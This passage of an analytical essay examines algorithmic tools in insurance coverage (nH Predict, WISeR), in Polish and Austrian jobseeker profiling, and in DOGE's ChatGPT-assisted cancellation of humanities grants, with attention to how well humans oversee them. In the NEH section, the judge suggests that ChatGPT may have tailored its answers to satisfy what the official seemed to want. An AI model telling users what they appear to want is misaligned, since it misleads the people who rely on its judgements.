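UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, uses a tool called nH Predict, made by its subsidiary naviHealth. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a commentary by a critic of the industry, the tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the person should need. Records of past stays show how long patients received care, which may differ from how long they needed it, since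 some presumably went home because their coverage ended rather than because they were well enough to manage there.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family disagreed and paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. In November 2023 his estate became the lead plaintiff in a federal lawsuit alleging that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict algorithm to deny care in breach of its contracts.

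The more serious allegation is that managers turned the forecast, which could simply help a family plan for discharge, into a target for staff. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the health news outlet STAT that internal documents set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. The commentary dates the target to 2023 and adds that staff who missed it risked discipline.

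One percent of a projected 20-day stay is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to each patient, it left almost no room for a slow recovery. If they applied it to an employee's average, she could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's. In both cases the employee formally kept her discretion, but using it made the target harder to meet. The Colorado child-protection teams also had a score, but they had no target for agreeing with it.

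Using the forecast as a target also makes the records poor evidence of its accuracy. If staff end stays close to the predicted day, the predictions will look accurate, and a model refitted on those records will be trained on stays that its own forecasts helped to shorten. Only data on what happened to patients afterwards, such as falls or returns to hospital, could show whether they left too soon.

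### What the appeals can show

The lawsuit alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People often quote the 90% as the tool's error rate, but it covers only the appealed denials.

Of 1,000 denials, about two would be appealed and an average of 1.8 reversed. Nobody has re-examined the other 998, so from these figures alone, the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 0.2% to nearly 100%. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the 90% reversal rate would overstate the share of wrong denials among the rest. But many patients with good cases go home without appealing because they are too ill or too poor to risk the bill. An appeal may also succeed because the doctor sent better paperwork, and the original denial may have been reasonable given what was in the file at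 the time.

HEALTH CARE un-covered reports figures from federal investigators that do not depend on the plaintiffs. When patients appealed against denied stays in skilled nursing facilities, insurers ultimately approved about 95% of the stays, and 97% of those that naviHealth had processed. This is strong evidence that the initial decisions in contested cases were usually wrong, but much weaker evidence against nH Predict, because the rate for naviHealth was barely higher than the overall rate.

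A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests that the software may have contributed, but the company also adopted the contractor's staff and procedures, so the increase could have come from any or all of them. Independent clinicians could learn more by reviewing a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed, for the same reason that the hotline needed a random sample of its unopened reports.

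### The company's reply and the lawsuit

UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides anything. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, who told Becker's that staff use the tool as a guide to what help a patient may need in the facility and at home. The spokesperson said coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

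The case now centres on that dispute. The judge dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrides them, but let the contract claims continue, since UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs therefore have to prove that software replaced those people, rather than that its forecasts were wrong. UnitedHealth calls the idea that nH Predict makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise".

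The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, left that question for later but required the company to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce the files of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board and records, back to November 2017, of evaluation, pay and discipline for the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations. It may withhold the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind the tool. The personnel records partly make up for this, because they are a better guide to how the tool was used. The same formula can be a harmless planning aid in one office and a binding limit in another.

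The case has not reached trial, and the court has not yet allowed the plaintiffs to represent other patients as a class. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the court gave them until 14 September 2026 to submit expert evidence on that point. By August, estates made up most of the named plaintiffs. That month, UnitedHealth filed *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026) to add a filed-rate defence, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. It wants to use this defence because the plaintiffs claim that patients overpaid for their insurance. In the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs object that UnitedHealth could have raised it months earlier. As of those filings, no court had decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage.

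### Laws that reserve refusals to clinicians

In September 2024, California responded to such disputes by enacting SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers may still use AI to help with the review, according to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*. They must ensure that these tools follow clinical criteria, do not discriminate and are open to audit, according to *California SB 1120* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws.

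The restriction applies only to refusals, which makes sense because an unjustified approval wastes money, while an unjustified refusal can leave someone untreated. It also gives patients a named profession to hold responsible. But the law only determines who must make the decision, and UnitedHealth already says its decisions follow clinical criteria and not the tool. A physician can still rubber-stamp refusals, especially if her employer measures her against a forecast. The rule also would not have helped the patients whom the care-management software overlooked, because nobody had requested anything for them that a physician could refuse.

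State laws may also do little for people with Medicare Advantage, because federal law blocked many of the state claims in the Minnesota case. But Generations' *New CMS WISeR Model Revives Concerns of Prior Authorization and Artificial Intelligence* notes that federal rules already require Medicare Advantage insurers to consider a patient's individual circumstances when they use algorithms.

### WISeR: paying companies to review requests

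Prior authorisation means that a doctor must get the insurer's approval for a treatment before the insurer will pay for it. Medicare Advantage plans made nearly 53 million such decisions in 2024, according to AcademyHealth (2026). Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has required approval for only a short list of services.

In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services began a six-year trial that lengthened the list of treatments subject to prior authorization in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, covers treatments such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Six private companies, one per state, use AI to help review requests for approval. If doctors don't request approval in advance,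 their claims are reviewed before Medicare pays.

CMS had reason to look at these services. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* (2026) cites a finding by KFF, a health-policy research group, that the average payment for skin substitutes rose from about $2,300 per service in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on WISeR services in 2024.

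A licensed clinician must review every denial, but CMS pays the companies a percentage of the spending they avert, which works against this safeguard. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, contrasts this with the contractors that normally process Medicare claims, which are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* gives the companies' share as up to 25% and quotes a warning from CMS's actuary that they had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

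CMS included two safeguards, but both look weak. A company loses its payment for a denial that a patient overturns on appeal, and poor scores for speed and accuracy reduce its rate. In Medicare Advantage, patients appealed about 12% of denials in 2023 and won a little over 80% of those appeals. If WISeR's patients appealed and won at the same rates, a company would lose its payment on only about one denial in ten. Records that the digital-rights group EFF (2026) obtained by suing CMS show that low quality scores cut payments by only 5–10%.

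The programme started badly, according to the same records. CMS expected answers within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. Two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix, the reviewer in Washington, denied more than it approved. In Ohio, Innovaccer warned CMS a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the system worked. Doctors there still complained of long waits, and one described three patients crying at the bedside. Hanson reports that in a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two. CMS sent letters to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork or patterns of denial. Genzeon, in New Jersey, took responsibility for its backlog, while Zyter, in Arizona,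 blamed technical faults that it said had not affected clinical review. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

Early figures from Texas suggest that the clinicians do not simply rubber-stamp the results of the first check, though the figures cover only one state over a short period. The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests there were approved at first, and 84% after a physician had reviewed the rest. The physicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that had failed the first check, which also means that the first check stopped many requests that a physician then found acceptable. EFF had asked for any tests of the tools' accuracy and bias, and it reports that little is known about how the tools work.

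In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against considering a repeal. CMS has postponed two of the planned services, including deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, but its planning documents list cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions.

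The first independent results appeared in October 2026. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, use of steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and use of the other targeted services by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that use of services that did not require approval did not change significantly, so the requirement probably caused the fall.

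The study cannot separate the effect of AI from that of the new requirement, because the comparison states had neither. Clerks with a checklist, or the nuisance of an extra form, might have reduced the numbers just as much. Neprash said the researchers could not yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". Finding out would require following the patients who went without treatment, much as Grimon and Mills traced children through hospital records in Colorado.

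## Employment offices: which jobseekers get support

WISeR's physicians in Texas often reversed the result of the first check. Clerks in Polish job centres were also allowed to correct their software's result, but seldom did. From 2014 to 2019, the software sorted every registered unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined what help the job centre could offer. Austria built a similar system, and Austrian courts spent five years considering whether advisers or the score would determine the decision.

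### Poland's three profiles

Poland's labour ministry introduced profiling in May 2014, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that officials wanted every office to identify people's difficulties in the same way and allocate money on the same principles.

Job centres recorded eight facts when a person registered, such as age, gender, disability and time out of work. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that another 15 came from a computer-based interview. The questions sounded open, but the software accepted only set answers, such as the 22 for the question about the main obstacle to returning to work. Each entry earned between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch, a regular review of digital rights. Eticas Foundation, which audits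 algorithms, says the points measured "distance from the labour market" and readiness to enter or return to it.

Based on their total points, 2% of people fell into profile I, 65% into profile II and 33% into profile III. The rules excluded people in profile III from most active programmes, which are meant to get people back into work. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be in profile III. The points measured how far people were from a job, not how much a course would help them. A ministry could defend withholding a course from someone it would not help, but someone far from a job may gain more from a course than someone close to getting one.

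The law created three profiles with different ranges of help, but it did not contain the scoring rules. Whoever decided how many points an answer earned therefore also decided who could have a training place, and parliament never voted on the scoring. *Changing social citizenship* argues that official talk of science and efficiency helped keep the subject out of politics. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, another study of the Polish system, observes that such tools often escape public attention because they are seen as purely technical.

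### Why clerks left the profile alone

Jobseekers had no right of appeal against their profile, although AlgorithmWatch reports that many complained under administrative law. Most did not know how the profiling worked. Clerks could formally change the result, but HIIG notes that the rules made this difficult.

*How Context Matters*, published in the Journal of European Social Policy in 2025, argues that research on why people defer to software has focused on the limits of human thinking. Its study of the Polish job centres found that policy, office organisation, professionalism and the technology also influenced how well staff could oversee the profiles.

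A clerk may leave a profile uncorrected even if she doesn't trust the computer. Accepting the profile takes no time, but if a change requires a written reason, making one takes several minutes while the next person waits, and it leaves a record that a supervisor may question. If the client then fails to find work, the mistake looks like hers, though nobody is likely to blame her for a profile the computer produced. And if she doesn't know how the points add up, she can hardly explain where they went wrong.

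Trust in the computer probably explains less. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. But a profile may be correct and still be useless to a clerk. If it always matched her own judgement, she wouldn't need it and would have no reason to change the profile.

The number of formal changes may also understate how often clerks disagreed with the computer. Clerks conducted the interviews, so one who thought a client belonged in profile II could choose a different one of the 22 obstacles without having to overrule the result. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) is about other clerks, who openly refused the computer's answer.

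Poland's Human Rights Commissioner, the national ombudsman, took the scheme to the Constitutional Tribunal. The main objection was that parliament should have specified in an act which data the tool could use, instead of leaving this to the government. The Tribunal ruled against the scheme, and the government ended it in 2019. Parliament could have met this objection by putting the same questionnaire into law. It would at least have had to debate the list of data in public, and members from rural districts might have asked why their constituents were so often put in profile III.

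### Austria's formula

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began work in 2016 on a system called AMAS, often known as the AMS algorithm. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a ruling by the country's highest administrative court, describes a statistical model that predicted the probability that a person would be employed for a certain number of days within a set period. The model used age group, gender, nationality group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation, career history, the regional job market and the length of the person's case at the AMS. Two thresholds divided jobseekers into groups with high, medium and low chances.

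The AMS planned to give most support to the middle group, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the emphasis for people with high chances was on finding a job quickly, while those with low chances kept access to 90–95% of support measures but lost the expensive specialised training. This exclusion was much milder than Poland's.

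The policy assumes that people with high chances of finding work will find it anyway and that expensive courses do little for people with low chances. If three jobseekers had chances of 70%, 40% and 10%, and a course would raise them to 75%, 50% and 30%, the third would gain the most, at 20 percentage points, but the policy would favour the second, who would gain ten. If the course would raise the third person's chance only to 12%, favouring the second would be right. The model's predictions would be the same in both cases, because it predicts whether someone will find work, not how much a course would help. Colorado's removal score had the same limitation.

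Critics objected most to the negative weights for women and for people with care duties, which could give a woman a lower score than a man with the same record. In the model's defence, a forecast that ignored women's poorer prospects would overestimate their chances of finding work. The effect on a particular woman depended on which threshold she was near. A deduction that moved her from the high to the medium group would bring her more support, whereas one that moved her from medium to low could deny her a place on a skilled-worker course.

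Wiener Zeitung's *Jedem Arbeitslosen das Seine?*, an essay from before the planned launch, argues for the system. Employment offices had long reserved programmes for target groups such as older people, the long-term unemployed and people returning to work. Each group rested on an implicit forecast of its members' chances, which nobody had debated. The AMS would keep giving these groups priority and add explicit forecasts. The essay makes a fair point that the old arrangement also relied on prediction. Critics can also find explicit weights more easily than implicit ones.

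AMAS left out motivation, addiction, debt and housing, and recorded education at only three levels. Advisers were supposed to supply the missing information. They had to interview the jobseeker, discuss the predicted chances and record any disagreement about them. NEGZ's slides on AI in public administration, *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), describe the score's intended role as that of a second opinion.

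### Five years in court

European data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so it mattered whether the adviser or the software made the decision. In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS from 1 January 2021, the day the AMS planned to make it compulsory, unless it had a proper legal basis by then. The authority accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers the final decision, but objected that the guidelines did not bind the AMS and that outsiders could not check compliance. It also warned that, with shorter consultations, advisers might routinely adopt the score.

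The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December, but the Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) overturned its judgment three years later. The higher court applied a ruling on credit scores that the EU's Court of Justice had issued two weeks earlier. Under that ruling, a score can itself count as an automated decision if it largely determines what the person using it does. A jobseeker's score could therefore count as one although an adviser formally made the final decision. Even if guidelines and training showed that advisers would also consider other factors, the score could still be decisive. The lower court had not established what those factors were or how much weight they would carry, so it had to reconsider the case.

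On 1 September 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court (BVwG) again ruled for the public employment service, the AMS. It found that advisers were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score in individual cases, in PPC Land's translation. Advisers could see a detailed explanation of a classification and ask a designated colleague to check it, and the software could not overwrite their corrections. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal.

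By then AMAS no longer existed. The ban had covered storing the data as well as using it, so the AMS had deleted everything connected with the system in autumn 2020 and lost almost all of its investment of about €2.5 million. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said after the ruling that the AMS would not revive the project and that today one would probably use AI instead of regression, the statistical method behind AMAS. The AMS is continuing its own research and exchanging ideas with employment services elsewhere in Europe.

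The court saw no sign that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite the guidelines and controls. But the AMS never made the system compulsory, so the court was partly predicting how staff would behave. Some advisers had used AMAS in a pilot that began in late 2018. Records of which scores they changed would have been better evidence than the guidelines, but presumably the AMS had to delete those records too.

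### What an override rate can show

The AMS had arrangements to track how often advisers corrected scores, so that managers could step in where staff accepted them routinely. A low correction rate is a sensible warning that advisers may be accepting scores without scrutiny, but it is not proof, because an accurate system would leave them little to correct. Advisers who know that managers are watching for too few corrections can also change a few borderline cases and go on accepting the rest.

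Suppose three offices each profile 1,000 people, and the clerks in each change ten profiles. All three would report an override rate of 1%, but their clerks could be working in completely different ways.

| Office | Profiles the software got wrong | Wrong profiles that clerks corrected | Correct profiles that clerks changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 200 | 0 | 10 |

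Office A has good software and attentive clerks. In office B, 190 people keep a wrong profile, and in office C the clerks have added ten mistakes to the 200 the software made. Only the figures for wrong and correct profiles distinguish the three offices.

A very low override rate is still grounds for suspicion. If clerks caught half of all errors and changed nothing else, an override rate of 1% would mean that only 2% of the profiles were wrong. Poland's system would then have had to sort people correctly 98% of the time using about two dozen set answers, which is hard to believe given that most job centres wanted the system changed.

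The most direct evidence of whether clerks catch mistakes comes from cases known to be wrong, such as those that Allegheny's technical fault created. An employment office can create its own by planting errors in practice files, for instance a missing disability or a wrong date of birth. It can also ask experienced caseworkers to reassess a random sample of real clients without seeing their profiles. Suppose they reassess 100 people and find 20 wrong profiles, of which the clerks had changed one. The clerks' true success rate would then probably be between almost zero and 25% (a 95% confidence interval), so even this small sample would rule out the possibility that they catch most mistakes.

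Leaving a client's disability out of the record is clearly an error, but choosing between profile II and profile III is partly a question of policy, and two good caseworkers may disagree. The office could have two people assess each client separately and count a profile as wrong only if both reject it.

Employment records are a less reliable check because, like UnitedHealth's records of rehabilitation stays, they are partly a result of the software's output. If a job centre refuses someone training because she is in profile III, and she then stays unemployed, her record appears to confirm the profile.

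An office can also test whether working conditions discourage clerks from correcting the software. It could waive the written justification for corrections in half of its branches, chosen at random, or give clerks there ten more minutes per client. If corrections rise in those branches while the software and the clientele stay the same, the software's accuracy alone cannot explain the earlier low correction rate. Managers would then have to check whether the extra corrections were right.

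None of these tests fully establishes whether a score is decisive, which was the Austrian court's question. An adviser who sees a low score before an interview may listen for reasons to believe it, sincerely conclude that the person's chances are poor, and see no reason to correct the score. To detect that influence, an employment service would have to hide the score from a random half of its advisers, much as the Colorado trial hid scores from some teams, and compare how the two halves classify similar people.

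## The US humanities endowment: which grants were cancelled

In the spring of 2025, two officials in Washington took about three weeks to sort and cancel more than 1,400 grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, had already awarded. They used a staff spreadsheet, a list of keywords and ChatGPT. The grants, worth over $100 million in total, were for scholars, writers, museums and universities.

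Scholarly societies, an authors' association and individual grantees sued. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (7 May 2026), federal judge Colleen McMahon reconstructed what had happened from emails, spreadsheets and depositions. The government had first given her 27 documents as the complete record, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. It produced about 3,700 more after she ordered it to search properly.

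### How the endowment normally chooses

Congress founded NEH in 1965 and set out in law who decides on its grants. In practice, a panel of experts reviews each proposal and NEH staff then make a recommendation. The National Council on the Humanities, which has 26 private members appointed by the president, advises the chair, who decides. The chair must hear from the council before approving or rejecting an application, unless the grant is small or the council takes too long. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that chairs follow the council's advice more than 90% of the time because they trust the peer review.

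NEH very rarely cancelled grants. Wolfson could recall only "a couple" of cases in his roughly two decades at the agency, in which the recipients had broken the grant terms. He knew of no grant that a new administration had cancelled because it disliked the subject.

Congress also authorised NEH to support work that reflects American cultural diversity, including the culture of "a minority, inner city, rural, or tribal community". It directed the chair to give particular regard to scholars and institutions that have traditionally been underrepresented. Officials could therefore have treated a project's focus on a minority community as a measurable sign that it served the agency's aim, but in 2025 they treated it as a reason to cancel the grant.

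### Staff ratings and a keyword list

In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed, and to stop funding what he called gender ideology. In February he told agency heads to review their grants within 30 days, in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the president's office.

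NEH's staff began by reviewing the grants awarded since January 2021, when President Biden took office. They rated each one high, medium, low or "N/A" (not applicable) for its connection with DEI, environmental justice and gender ideology. Michael McDonald, then the acting chair, testified that the review was meant to identify grants that might be cancelled. The ratings alone did not lead to any cancellations.

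On 12 March, two DOGE officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met NEH's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words he called "Detection Codes". They included "gay", "tribal" and "immigrants", but also "equality", "citizenship" and "melting pot". He sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", and later admitted that these labels were subjective.

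A keyword search cannot distinguish a project that promotes an idea from one that studies it, and a search for "citizenship" could also return a book about ancient Rome. The grants Fox labelled the craziest included one for a virtual-reality tour of two sites in the American Southwest, guided by voices from Native American communities, and another for public programmes on struggles for democracy as seen from California and the West.

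The next day Wolfson sent Fox and Cavanaugh the staff's spreadsheet. The two men started from it and added grants they chose themselves. Cavanaugh testified that they looked at each project's short description, the size of the grant and whether any money remained to be paid. They did not open the applications, the reviewers' assessments or the projects' websites.

### The question put to ChatGPT

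NEH's staff had found nothing in the N/A grants that fell under the president's orders. Fox went through these grants again to find more to cancel. He gave ChatGPT each grant's description from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to reply "factually" in fewer than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." and adding a brief explanation. Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions this way, according to a list of the evidence published by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs.

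The words "at all" made the test very easy to meet. Almost any project about people has some connection with diversity or inclusion, even if it is only a museum's hope that everyone will feel welcome. The staff's scale had at least separated high connections from low ones, but a yes-or-no answer grouped passing mentions with central themes. It also left Fox with no score for setting a stricter threshold later.

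Fox did not define DEI, so he left the most important policy choice in the exercise to ChatGPT, a commercial product. He admitted he was unsure how it interpreted the term, which can mean a hiring policy, a staff training course or, more loosely, any attention to a minority. If Fox had limited it to programmes that prefer some applicants over others, a history of a massacre would presumably not have counted as DEI.

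The required format made the answers less useful too. An answer of 120 characters, or about 20 words, has little room to express doubt or weigh one feature of a project against another. A language model also generates text in order, so if it is told to start with "Yes" or "No", it generates the verdict first and then an explanation to fit, unless it works through the question beforehand.

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated question that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and gave them to satisfy him. This is plausible, but she had no experiment to support it. One could test it by giving the model the same descriptions with a neutral question, or asking whether each project was unrelated to DEI, and counting how many answers changed.

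### Plastic cities and ancient manuscripts

One of the 1,162 projects was a history called "How the City Became Plastic". It examined how the plastics industry persuaded or pressured American city governments between 1950 and 1980 to rewrite their building codes and waste rules in its favour. ChatGPT's output for this project was "Yes", followed by an explanation that the industry had influenced officials, with effects on waste management and infrastructure codes, and then the tag "#DEI".

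The explanation is a fair summary of the project but contains nothing about diversity, equity or inclusion, so anyone who read it with the verdict could have seen that it did not support it. The answer is also about 180 characters long, 50% more than Fox had allowed, and includes the phrase "This description", which ACLS says the full prompt told ChatGPT not to use. Fox may have added that instruction partway through, but the length limit was in every version of the prompt that the parties describe. Because the reply broke such a simple rule, it was a poor basis for a decision about somebody's research.

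The other project aimed to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses but left out of the Hebrew Bible, such as the Book of Jubilees. The researchers planned to photograph damaged, fragmentary manuscripts at many wavelengths of light to make the text legible, and then reconstruct it. According to the project description, the writings would give insight into Jewish thought two thousand years ago. ChatGPT classified the project as DEI in one sentence that referred to this Jewish thought.

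The answer about the manuscripts does at least refer to something in the project's description. "Yes" is defensible if any mention of a religious minority counts as a connection with DEI, so the fault lies mainly in the question, and a clearer definition might have saved the manuscripts project. It is hard to think of a definition that would make the answer about the plastics project right, so somebody needed to read the answers to catch that error.

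The opinion contains many more examples. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of the laws of classical Rome, and the digitisation of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979. A whaling museum had described its planned exhibition as "inclusive", and ChatGPT called this "aligned with DEI principles". McMahon questioned which marginalised group the exhibition was supposed to involve.

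### One list, with errors in one direction

Fox then combined the two reviews. He copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale", alongside grants that the staff had flagged. ACLS reports that he marked all the staff-flagged grants as involving DEI, so a "low" rating now had the same effect as a "high" one.

This procedure could only add grants to the list. ChatGPT could change an N/A to a "Yes", but nobody gave it the grants rated "low" to see whether some should become a "No". If both the staff and ChatGPT made mistakes at random, Fox's method would keep every mistake that counted against a grant and correct many that counted in its favour.

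The NEH review also reversed the usual relationship between staff and software. In Allegheny County, screeners can depart from the tool's recommendation. At NEH, software was used to review the judgement of staff, and its answers prevailed even though the staff knew the agency's grants. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", which implies that he checked them, but neither he nor the government could name any grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

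### The acting chair's objections

By law, the chair, McDonald, should have caught these errors. He received the lists, but nobody told him where the explanations came from. He testified that he had not known ChatGPT was used and did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to cancel.

On 31 March, Fox wrote to McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer him to "remain on our side". Cavanaugh later testified that no such pressure had come from the White House and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. McDonald replied the next day that there was "no justification" for cancelling a project when the rationale itself showed that it had no DEI component, but added that "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

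McDonald could tell from the explanations alone that some verdicts were wrong, even without knowing that software had written them. In this respect he was better informed than Allegheny's screeners, who saw only a score and never identified the technical fault behind it. But the screeners could act on their doubts, though sometimes only with a supervisor's approval, while McDonald believed that he could not act on his.

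He did not oppose the whole exercise. He testified that he understood the aim as a "clean slate". According to ACLS, he and Wolfson compiled the list of grants to keep, so NEH's leaders may have had some influence over which grants survived. He said in his deposition that he had been "the final decider". His own email contradicted this, so McMahon did not believe him. He could not explain why DOGE had kept a grant for 200 encyclopedia entries on Virginia in the revolutionary era while cancelling other grants that mentioned inclusiveness.

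The cancellation notices went out between 1 and 3 April. DOGE staff drafted them, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside NEH's email system. In their complaint, published by Just Security as *Am Council of Learned Socs. v. McDonald* (2026), the scholarly societies allege that McDonald told staff a day later that he had not known the full scope of the cancellations. NEH's chief information officer wrote to one group of grantees that staff like him "didn’t realize it was happening".

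The cancellation letters gave grantees little to contest. One version stated that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities and that NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. It also claimed that the recipient had failed to comply with the terms of the grant, although nobody had checked. It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, so the historian of plastic could not have learned from it that somebody had misunderstood the project. It gave McDonald's address for "only urgent questions".

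Some recipients had already planned their work around the grants. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who teaches English at Pennsylvania State University, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a 1962 temple theft and the antiquities trade. She alleges that NEH required her to take a year's leave to write it. DOGE cancelled the grant four weeks before it was due to begin.

In all, DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation. About 40 grants awarded under Biden survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein.

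### What the court held

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds.

McMahon held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The government may choose what to say itself, and Congress may decide which activities to fund, but the government may not withdraw money for private scholars' work because it dislikes the viewpoint it finds there. NEH grants pay for such work, and their terms require scholars to state that their views are not necessarily the agency's. McMahon found that DOGE had cancelled grants because it disliked the DEI viewpoint it found in them. She found that DOGE also violated the amendment by targeting grants because of their association with the Biden administration.

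The cancellations also violated the equal-protection component of the Fifth Amendment. DOGE had selected grants by race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation, using Fox's keywords and ChatGPT's explanations. McMahon compared two projects involving veterans. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for discussions of the experiences of Chinese American veterans, and "No" for a reading programme for veterans in West Texas, because it "focuses on veterans". Fox defended this kind of reasoning in his deposition, agreeing that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black Americans after the Civil War, was DEI because it focused on "a singular race".

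Finally, DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants. Congress gave NEH's chair the power over its funding, and the president's orders told DOGE only to advise agency heads. The government had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's role was "purely advisory". But McMahon concluded from the emails and testimony that DOGE had made the decisions at NEH, and that McDonald's name on the letters was "a fig leaf".

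The judge permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations. The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that the government must withdraw the letters but does not have to pay the grants immediately. Recipients may have to sue separately for the money in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government.

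### Whose classifications they were

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any selection by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this outright because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, made a connection with DEI the criterion, and copied the answers into the lists it used to cancel grants. She wrote that once the government adopts a program's classifications in an official decision, they are "the Government’s own for constitutional purposes". She compared the argument to a lawyer blaming ChatGPT for invented cases in a brief.

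On this reasoning, an agency cannot defend itself by saying that it didn't know how a model works. Fox's uncertainty about what "DEI" meant in ChatGPT's answers counted against him, as did his admission that he had done nothing to prevent it from discriminating by race. The principle seems right, because otherwise an agency could escape responsibility by choosing software it did not understand.

The case was easy in one respect, because Fox had also told the court that he agreed with several of the classifications. Suppose instead that an official wants a neutral ranking and buys a model without knowing that it marks down projects on one religion. Under McMahon's rule, the ranking would still count as the agency's own. But equal-protection claims often depend on whether the government meant to discriminate, and a court would have much less evidence that it did.

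McMahon did not forbid agencies to use AI. McDonald testified that he thought it unsuitable for this task, but the court did not make his opinion a rule. The ruling would apply equally to an official who sorted the same grants by hand for the same reasons. McMahon also wrote that it did not matter whether a label was correct, so the cancellations would have been unlawful even if a program had identified DEI perfectly. NEH could probably use a language model to find grantees with overdue financial reports, as long as the chair decides what to do about them. The decision comes from a trial court, so other judges are free to disagree with it.

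### The government's defence and the appeal

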